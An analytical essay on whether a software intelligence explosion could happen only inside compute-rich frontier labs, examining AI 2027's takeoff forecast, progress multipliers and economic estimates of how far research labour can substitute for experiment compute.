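# Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Happen Only Inside Compute-Rich Frontier Labs?

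## The claim and the resources it depends on

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems make the next round of improvements, and progress accelerates without needing more hardware. Many forecasts place it inside a frontier lab, one of the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models and own or rent the largest computing clusters. The argument is that only these companies have enough of the resources the process requires.

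In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that certainty, arguing that the explosion may not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or if some other input runs short.

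Where a software intelligence explosion happens would determine who could watch or stop it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that much of the evidence would exist only inside the companies, which use their new systems internally before anyone else sees them. If a government knew the explosion could happen in only five companies, it could send auditors to all five. If the explosion could also start in a startup on rented chips, those auditors might miss it.

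### How a model is made and improved

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. A language model's training begins with a long phase called pretraining, when it learns to predict text word by word. A shorter phase, called fine-tuning, then shapes its behaviour or improves particular skills. Pretraining the largest models can occupy big data centres for months. Developers also write programs, known as scaffolding, that let the finished model browse the web or work in a team with other copies of itself.

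A developer can build a better model in two ways. One is to use more computing power and more data with much the same method. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. The other way is to improve the software, which covers everything except the hardware, including the structure of the network, the training procedure, the choice of data and the scaffolding.

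Researchers track part of the software side through algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Training compute is the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Algorithmic efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use. That measure is based on the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text. It misses a good deal, because some advances give models abilities that no amount of training compute could give them before.

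AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces these better models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the engineering as writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing training. It describes the research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. People used to do all of this work. Anthropic's model Claude now writes most of the company's code, and the feedback loop depends on how much of the remaining work AI can take over.

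### The feedback loop

An automated researcher is a running copy of an AI model that does AI R&D work a human would otherwise do. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better AI systems. Better software can feed this loop by reducing the compute needed to run a model, so that the same chips can run more copies of it. It can also make training more efficient, so that the same chips can train a more capable model and each copy does better work.

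Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose a fixed stock of chips can run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. The loop accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. In this model, researchers need chips only to think, not to run experiments. Much of the dispute about where an intelligence explosion could happen is about what changes when they need chips for experiments too.

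The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Self-sustaining acceleration is growth in AI capability that speeds up even while human labour and compute stay fixed. A lab with a steady progress multiplier of three would make three years' worth of software progress in one year, but this would not be an intelligence explosion because the pace would not be rising. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the present feedback loop, in which AI helps improve AI software, is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

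### What the computing power is for

"Compute" is shorthand for computing power, and a lab spends it in four ways that matter differently here.

Labs use experiment compute to test research ideas, such as by training small models to compare two methods or checking whether a trick that worked at one size still works at ten times the size. They use final training compute to produce the model they release. They use inference compute to run a model after training, whether to answer questions from the public, which brings in revenue, or to run copies of the model as automated researchers for the lab itself.

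Final training runs take a small part of AI developers' spending on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23% and 12% of the spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

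Serving customers is the other large use of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for R&D and half for inference. Running the automated researchers themselves could take little compute by comparison. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, projects that the leading company of 2027 will use 5 to 10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

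### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the case for the frontier labs runs as follows.

1. Fast software progress needs a great many experiments.
2. It needs a great many automated researchers.
3. It needs the strongest available model to do the researching.
4. Only the leading labs have all three.

So if the explosion happens, it happens in one of them.

The premise about experiments has support from people who do the work. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, with paradigm-shifting ideas arriving years apart. If so, the pace depends largely on how many experiments a lab can run at once and how soon it gets the results. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering has sped up by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because better algorithms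 require experiment compute as well as labour. Both accounts describe current research in organisations with plenty of chips, so they are weaker evidence about what a group with few chips and a very large supply of automated labour could do.

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a lab that has just finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Chan and colleagues calculate that one frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if models of expert quality need about as much compute to run as today's models do. By the same calculation, an outsider with a hundredth of the chips could run tens of thousands of automated researchers, which is still more than the thousands of people each frontier company employs. The premise therefore excludes outsiders only if the loop needs millions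 of researchers, or if outsiders cannot get a good enough model.

The premise about the strongest model concerns that second possibility. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius. If so, an outsider cannot make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it. An outsider can still get a decent model, either by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The premise therefore needs evidence that the remaining gap in quality matters for AI research in particular. If some fixed level of skill is enough to start the loop, being behind only delays an outsider.

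Whether only the leading labs have everything a software intelligence explosion would need depends partly on how many chips they can use. Analysts count different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier division and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with wide margins of error on most of them. Together, these five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, while five large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total, by Epoch AI's count.

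So the premise has to mean that nobody else has both that many chips and a model that good, which is more plausible than the claim that nobody else has chips. In the most recent periods that Denain and Wu could match, OpenAI's R&D compute budget was over twenty times Z.ai's and about thirty-five times MiniMax's. The concentration also seems to be growing, since OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled.

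### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"The explosion happens in a frontier lab" can mean that the loop can start only there, that it will start there first, or that only a frontier lab can keep it going. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

To show that the loop can start only in a frontier lab, someone would have to identify a minimum number of experiments, number of researchers or model quality below which the loop does not speed up at all. They would then have to show that every outsider is below that minimum and will stay there. A single good counterexample would refute the claim, such as a small team whose automated research visibly accelerated on a few thousand rented chips. The minimum could also fall, because if algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, an experiment that needs a large cluster this year may need only a small one in three years.

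It is much easier to show that a software intelligence explosion would start first in a frontier lab than that it would happen only there. The claim about timing requires only that the leaders' head start in models and compute outweigh any advantage an outsider might have from a better method. Estimates of how many months outsiders are behind help test this directly. But even if the claim is well supported, a second explosion could follow elsewhere six months later, and a regulator who took "first" to mean "only" would be unprepared for it.

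The claim about sustaining the loop needs evidence on how the requirements grow as the software improves. If each gain requires larger experiments than the last, a small group might start a brief acceleration and then run out of chips, while a large lab continued. The small group could also continue if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the questions get harder. It might also use its early gains to raise money and rent more chips, in which case the loop would have started outside a large computing cluster and then moved into one.

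### How much compute can matter

By definition, a software intelligence explosion must be able to run on a fixed stock of chips, even as the number of automated researchers grows. This creates a tension in the argument that it would happen only inside compute-rich frontier labs. Compute must matter enough to shut outsiders out, but not so much that a frontier lab with fixed compute also stalls.

Economists would frame the question using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as experiment compute. When it is very low, the two are like taxi drivers and taxis, where hiring more drivers doesn't help once every taxi is in use. The lab with a million automated researchers soon has most of them waiting for chips. When it is high, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they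 run. The lab then keeps accelerating, but a competitor with fewer chips can also substitute research labour for compute.

Forethought gives the standard reasons why the loop might not stall. It suggests that better algorithms will reduce the compute each experiment needs, that AI researchers will learn to predict large results from small trials, and that work may shift to areas such as scaffolding that need little compute. It cites OpenAI's success in forecasting some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. These suggestions are reasonable, but they may not be enough, and each would also help developers outside the frontier labs. Forethought measures the loop's strength by how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and a value above 1 means acceleration. Allowing for fixed hardware lowers its best guess from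 about 1 to 4 to about 0.5 to 2, a range that includes both explosion and stall. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on compute mixed, because the limited data rule out an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they must.

The most promising way to make the argument consistent is to distinguish the amount of compute from its growth. Perhaps experiments must be above a certain size to be informative, and a frontier lab already has enough chips to run them while an outsider does not. Fixed compute would then exclude the outsider without holding back the lab, at least until efficiency gains reduced the size needed. Alternatively, outsiders may be excluded because they lack the strongest model, not because they can't run the experiments, and compute may matter mainly because it was needed to create that model.

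A frontier lab can also shift compute from serving customers to R&D, an option a small competitor lacks. If about half its compute serves customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, it could roughly double its R&D compute by turning those customers away. It could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays the rent on its chips.

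## How AI 2027 and other takeoff models place the explosion in one company

The best-known forecast of a software intelligence explosion inside a single company is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its five writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They also published the estimates behind the story, so readers can check which parts of the plot come from calculations and which the writers chose.

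### The companies in the scenario

AI 2027 places the explosion in OpenBrain, a company invented to avoid singling out a real one, with competitors 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research and keeps the strongest for its own use. By August 2027 it has 20% of the world's AI compute. American companies together have 70%, so OpenBrain's American rivals hold about half of the world's compute between them. Yet in July 2027 those rivals are only releasing systems close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain's lead over them therefore depends more on its models than on its share of compute.

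In AI 2027, China has 10% of the world's AI compute, and nearly all of it goes to one project, DeepCent. A summary by the AI Futures Project compares this to the compute of a single top American lab. DeepCent has also stolen one of OpenBrain's models. Even so, it moves at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, which the scenario attributes mainly to its shortage of compute. Its AI systems multiply research speed by 10, against 25 for OpenBrain's. So even in AI 2027, a second acceleration is under way in China while OpenBrain's continues.

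AI 2027 gives small outsiders no role. An open-weight model matches one of OpenBrain's older systems in early 2026, but the scenario does not describe what anyone does with it. Of the competitors whose progress it describes in any detail, the one with the least compute is a national project with a tenth of the world's supply.

### The takeoff forecast step by step

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and estimate how long it would then take to reach superintelligence with no increase in training compute. Their median estimate is about a year. They divide the year into steps between four milestones, each with its own progress multiplier.

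| Milestone | What the system can do | Progress multiplier | Time for humans alone to reach the next milestone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human engineer, faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
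| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess how long human researchers would need on a fixed stock of chips. They then speed up that work by the multiplier, which rises smoothly from one milestone to the next. Nineteen years of human work, done at a rate that climbs from 25 to 250 times normal, takes about 0.3 years. These figures are medians, and the 80% interval for this step runs from two weeks to 56 years. Professional forecasters they consulted expected the step to take about a year. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

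Whether a model counts as a superhuman coder depends partly on the company running it. The company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, with each finishing tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer. For OpenBrain, this means running about 200,000 copies of the model, the equivalent of 50,000 such coders. By the same arithmetic, a company with a hundredth of OpenBrain's chips and about 17 researchers would also have a superhuman coder if it could get the same model. The threshold depends on the number of chips per researcher, so reaching this first milestone doesn't by itself require a giant company.

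A superhuman coder makes writing code perhaps 100 times faster, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to speed up research only fivefold because experiments still take time to run. Most of the gain comes from using the same chips better. The company can give all its compute to the most important project without leaving chips idle while people write code. It can also shrink experiments, catch bugs before a run starts, and stop a run once the result is clear. A lab with few chips could also do most of this.

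The two highest multipliers depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the median respondent estimated that a company whose researchers all had the taste of its best would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where all had median taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent researcher as two such jumps above the best human. Two jumps multiply speed by about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. They agree that without better taste, adding labour would soon bring sharply diminishing returns. Davidson reports in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that common economic estimates imply a maximum speed-up from labour alone of somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

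### Where the multiplier of 25 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. They got 417 by multiplying the separate speed-ups together, but set that figure aside as too high. A chain of hypothetical changes to OpenBrain gave 26, and a survey of frontier-lab staff gave 24.

The chain is where compute enters. It starts by making everyone at OpenBrain work 30 times faster with the same number of chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this cuts progress per working hour to 22% of normal, and 30 times 22% is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the result nearly 8, a small difference beside the other uncertainties.)

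The next step adds 30 times as many workers. They share the same chips, so progress rises only about threefold, mostly because they can plan experiments more carefully and stop them sooner. At this point, 900 times as much labour produces about 21 times as much progress. Raising every worker to the level of the company's best researcher multiplies progress by another 2.5. Finally, copies of one model may share the same blind spots. Adjusting for this with a multiplier, a wide guess of 0.28 to 0.95, lowers the total to about 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

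The 22% comes from two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people answered a question about how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end. That poll did not ask about having less compute. On Slack, six AI safety researchers estimated their speed both with ten times the compute and with a tenth of it. Their median answers were 1.18 and 0.6 times their current speed, and their estimates for a tenth of the compute ranged from 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought frontier researchers depend more on compute than these six do, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. They then extended that figure from a tenfold cut in compute to a thirtyfold one.

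The estimate of how much compute matters depends heavily on six replies and an adjustment. Without the adjustment, the first step in the chain would give about 14 instead of 7. If the most pessimistic reply were right, it would give less than 3.

The survey behind the figure of 24 is a partial check. In March 2024, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies considered a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times faster. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 20, with a central value of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because about half of current progress comes from training compute rather than software, and then multiplied it by 2.5 for higher skill. The close agreement between 24 and 26 offers limited reassurance, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 and the top of each interval is more than ten times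 the bottom. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the polls "better than nothing", and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### What the compute estimates imply for an outsider

Suppose every tenfold cut in compute leaves a lab with 40% of its speed. A lab with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute would then move at 40% of OpenBrain's speed, and a lab with a hundredth would move at 16%. If OpenBrain needed one year to get from superhuman coder to superintelligence, the smaller lab would need a little over six, assuming it started with an equally good model and neither lab added chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland were comfortable extending this guess to a thirtyfold cut but thought a hundredfold cut was too far.

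The rule assigns some speed to even the smallest lab, so a calculation of this kind can show that an outside lab would be slow, but not that the loop could not start there. Establishing a minimum useful size for experiments would require other evidence.

A later calculation suggests a much larger slowdown. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's newer model and cuts the compute for experiments, automated researchers and training all tenfold. Takeoff becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. One reason is that a discovery improves a model only after the lab spends compute on training with it. A lab with a tenth of the training compute needs better software to reach the same capability, and those further improvements are harder to find. If each doubling of software efficiency makes the next proportional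 gain twice as hard, the slowdown in takeoff is found by multiplying the slowdown in research by ten and taking the square root. Research that runs 2.5 times slower, as in the 40% guess, would then make takeoff five times slower.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a frontier lab, uses an intermediate rule in which research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute. The table applies all three rules to smaller labs. The right-hand column is an extrapolation in every case.

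| Rule | Speed with 10% of the compute | Speed with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland: each tenfold cut leaves 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Gan: speed follows the square root of compute | 32% | 10% |
| *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*: each tenfold cut makes takeoff six times slower | 17% | 3% |

DeepCent is a rough test of which rule fits the scenario. With half of OpenBrain's compute, it would have 76% of OpenBrain's speed under the 40% rule and 58% under the sixfold rule. The second figure is much closer to the half speed in the story. So either AI 2027 assumes a stronger effect of compute than its takeoff forecast does, or DeepCent's weaker models account for much of the difference.

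All of these figures hold compute fixed, which matters a great deal for an outsider. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Gan shows that a lab starting a year late can therefore follow exactly the same research path by devoting a quarter as large a share of its compute to research. By the same logic, a separate lab with a quarter of the leader's chips, the same growth rate and an equally good starting model could follow the leader at most a year behind. With 1% of the chips, it would be at most about 40 months behind, instead of needing ten times as long as the leader, as it would with fixed compute. This assumes that a small lab could keep buying or renting chips that fast, which it may not be able to do.

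### Eth and Davidson's condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report measures the loop's strength with r, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next ones take 19 days, 12 days and about a week. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, so even a loop that dies away can be alarming for a while, wherever it starts.

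Historical estimates of r vary by field. Epoch AI's median for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate for AI as a whole above the image-recognition figure because efficiency data leave out improvements such as scaffolding and new abilities. They then lower it because researchers made these gains while their compute was growing, and the added compute may have caused some of them.

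Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast implies a much higher r, about 4. They suppose that ten years' worth of research gets AI to the level of a median researcher at a frontier company, and that five more would get it to the level of the best. Cumulative effort then grows by half, or about 0.6 of a doubling, while the value of the AI's labour rises fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. They expect full automation to speed up software progress by a factor of 8 at first, compared with 25 in AI 2027. AI 2027's pace is therefore at the fast end even among people who think an explosion is likely.

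The condition for acceleration, that r is above 1, does not depend on how many chips the lab has. If r has the same value above 1 on ten thousand chips as on ten million, both labs accelerate, and the small one starts from a slower pace. The condition would favour a frontier lab only if r were higher at larger scale. Eth and Davidson suggest one way this could happen, which is that each increase in computing power may have made new, easy discoveries possible. A lab confined to a scale that others passed years ago would then find most of the easy discoveries already made, although it could still use the published ones.

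### Experiment compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 forecasts in December 2025 with a more detailed model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The earlier timelines forecast had counted only labour as an input to software progress. Adding experiment compute accounted for about one year of the three-to-five-year delay in the median date for a superhuman coder.

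In the new model, coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a lab runs. Each can only partly replace the other, and ten times the compute gives less than ten times the experiments. The lab's research taste multiplies the value of those experiments. This progress makes software more efficient, though each gain is harder than the last. Better software yields a more capable AI, which has better research taste.

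Once AI does all the coding, extra coders add less and less because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest takeoffs then usually depend on research taste improving faster than research gets harder. With Lifland's settings, this happens in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

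An outsider that obtained a frontier lab's model would start with the same taste, since taste belongs to the model, but would fall behind later because it had less compute to train the successor. The project's 2026 revision, *Q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), strengthens this effect by simulating the training run that puts each software improvement into use, which also makes takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland has pointed out that the December model leaves out a shift to research that needs less compute once AI labour is plentiful, which would have the opposite effect.

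Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff happens than on when it starts, and many of its 33 parameters are guesses. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, has only eight parameters and still produces at least a 300-fold increase in research output by 2035 in most simulations. It assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates. A frontier lab might count on that growth more safely than an outsider could.

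### How much of the location is an assumption

Kokotajlo and Lifland simulated only the leading project, so they did not test whether the explosion would start in the largest lab or a smaller one. They also chose the project's head start of 3 to 9 months and its 20% share of the world's compute. The December model likewise takes the leading project's compute and staff as inputs. Gan's model includes the rival only as a limit on how long the leader can wait.

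Even the progress multiplier does not reflect differences in compute between companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate it for any company by combining that company's AI systems with OpenBrain's projected staff and chips. They did this to keep the number from jumping whenever a company hired people or bought hardware, and it works well for comparing AI systems. But a multiplier of 10 for DeepCent describes how useful its AI would be with OpenBrain's staff and chips, not its own. A small lab with a copy of OpenBrain's best model would have the same multiplier as OpenBrain, however slowly the lab's research progressed.

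In every version of these takeoff models, if two labs have equally good AI and use similar methods, the one with more compute moves faster, and the gap in capability widens as both accelerate. This is a good argument that the explosion would come first in a frontier lab, but a weak argument that it would happen only there. A rival six months behind OpenBrain on the same path would reach superintelligence in October 2028 instead of April. For the leader to be the only lab to get there, it or someone else would have to stop the others in those six months.

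The size of the lead is also in doubt. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he no longer expected any company to be as far ahead as OpenBrain. The 2026 revision found that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. It found the scenario's six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models about right, although the gap was four months on one combined benchmark. The scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of compute in 2026 still looked reasonable. But the revision found no sign that China had merged its AI companies' research into one national effort, as it had by then in the scenario.

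These models also leave little room for an outsider to win by having a better idea. In all of them, software improves smoothly as research effort accumulates, so a lab that starts level with another but puts in less effort always falls behind. None of the simulations includes a small group that finds a much more efficient way to train AI models, which would break this pattern.

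## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated what compute is worth to a lab by polling a handful of researchers. Economists have a standard formula for problems of this kind, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which gives the output of two inputs that work together. For AI research it looks like this:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1−a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

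Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour (human or automated) and C is experiment compute. All three are multiples of a frontier lab's present level, so L = 10 means ten times its current labour, and L = C = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight a is between 0 and 1. At a = 0.5, 1% more labour would speed up the lab's progress today as much as 1% more compute.

The exponent ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. It is related to the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), by σ = 1/(1−ρ). Labour and compute are complements when ρ is below 0 (σ below 1) and substitutes when ρ is above 0. Taxis and taxi drivers are an extreme case of complements. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = L^a × C^(1−a). Each extra unit of labour then adds less output than the one before, but enough labour can still raise output to any level.

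### Why unlimited researchers reach a ceiling

Davidson works through an example with ρ = −0.2 and a = 0.5 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The labour term in the formula then contains L^(−0.2), or 1/L^0.2, so it shrinks as labour grows. With these values and the lab's compute held at its present level, a hundred times the labour makes progress about 6 times as fast, a thousand times makes it 10 times as fast, and a hundred thousand times makes it 20 times as fast. The labour term approaches zero as labour grows without limit, so progress can never exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32, times today's pace, however many researchers the lab adds.

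For any amount of compute C, the ceiling is C × (1−a)^(1/ρ). A lab's top speed is therefore proportional to its compute, which makes the formula useful for judging where a software intelligence explosion could happen. The table gives Davidson's ceilings for the lab and, as an illustration, the same calculation for a group with 1% of the lab's compute and unlimited researchers. Both columns show multiples of the lab's present pace.

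| ρ | σ | Ceiling for the lab | Ceiling with 1% of the lab's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.02 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.04 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 0.06 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 1.02 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

At ρ = −0.2, the small group can reach at most about a third of the lab's present pace, but at ρ = −0.1 it could eventually go ten times faster than the lab does now. The two cases differ by only 0.08 in σ, and nobody has measured σ for AI research anywhere near that precisely.

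### The same group under a gentler formula

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates the pace of AI R&D as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same labour as the lab but 1% of its compute, a group would move at 0.01^0.45, or about 13%, of the lab's pace. It would need about 43 times the lab's labour to catch up. In the CES example with ρ = −0.2, that much labour would bring the group to only 14% of the lab's pace.

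The figure of 43 depends heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. The group needs 7 times the lab's labour with the first pair and about 46,000 times with the second. He also intends the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and the cut in compute here is a hundredfold.

"Labour" in Greenblatt's formula means how fast people work, and he thinks hiring more people at ordinary speed helps much less. So the group would need a staff as large and skilled as the lab's, with everyone working 43 times faster. A startup with twenty employees would also have to make up for its smaller staff. It could use automated researchers, but they need chips too.

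The lab would also be using automated researchers. If both sides multiply their labour by 43, the group reaches the lab's old pace while the lab speeds up about eightfold, so the gap is as wide as before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues more generally that a new technique matters much for competition only if it helps labs with little compute far more than labs with a lot.

The lab's compute is also growing, by about threefold a year according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. Under Greenblatt's formula, a year of that growth makes research 1.6 times as fast, even if labour doesn't improve. A group that could not buy more chips would need to multiply its labour, relative to the lab's, by about 2.5 each year to avoid falling further behind.

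### What the companies' own spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' own data. It starts from a model in which the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate θA^φF^λ, where θ is a constant and F is the CES combination of labour and research compute. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is above 1, each percentage improvement is easier to find than the one before. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort when research happens in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a group with 1% of a lab's labour and compute improves its algorithms 10% as fast.

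Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI system can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so labour grows in step with A. On fixed hardware, progress keeps accelerating under these conditions:

- if σ is below 1, only when φ is above 1
- if σ is exactly 1, when φ + aλ is above 1
- if σ is above 1, when φ + λ is above 1

With σ below 1, research effort levels off, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas are getting easier to find. But then even a fixed team of human researchers would set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

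None of the three conditions includes the amount of compute, and neither does Eth and Davidson's condition on r. The argument that an explosion needs a frontier lab therefore has to rest on how fast each side progresses and how far it gets before slowing down.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute that will do the research. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company shifts towards compute, and the size of the shift depends on σ. Their data have 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compare research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of compute.

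This gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, companies used about six times as much compute per employee each time its price halved relative to wages, which would make labour and compute easy substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. If a new method has to work on the largest models, researchers need to test it at near full size, and those tests take more compute as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training, which gives the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. This version estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 allowing for errors in the data). A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically compatible with zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve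 nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

The estimates conflict because chips became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on chips as chip prices fell, as one would expect if compute could replace labour. But if the relevant price is that of a frontier-sized experiment, companies kept buying an input as its price rose, so they probably can't do without it.

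Neither number is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate based on experiments could be "badly wrong."

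The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fit to the data. The estimate of σ therefore depends on how headcount varied with prices among observations with similar training compute. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that fit comes from how they constructed the research compute figures.

The estimate based on raw compute has a different problem, because it makes labour too easy a substitute for compute. With σ = 2.58 and equal weights, a group with 1% of the lab's compute could match the lab with three times its labour, and a group with no compute would need only slightly more. The estimate may describe how company budgets changed between 2014 and 2024, but nobody thinks a lab could replace its whole cluster by tripling its staff.

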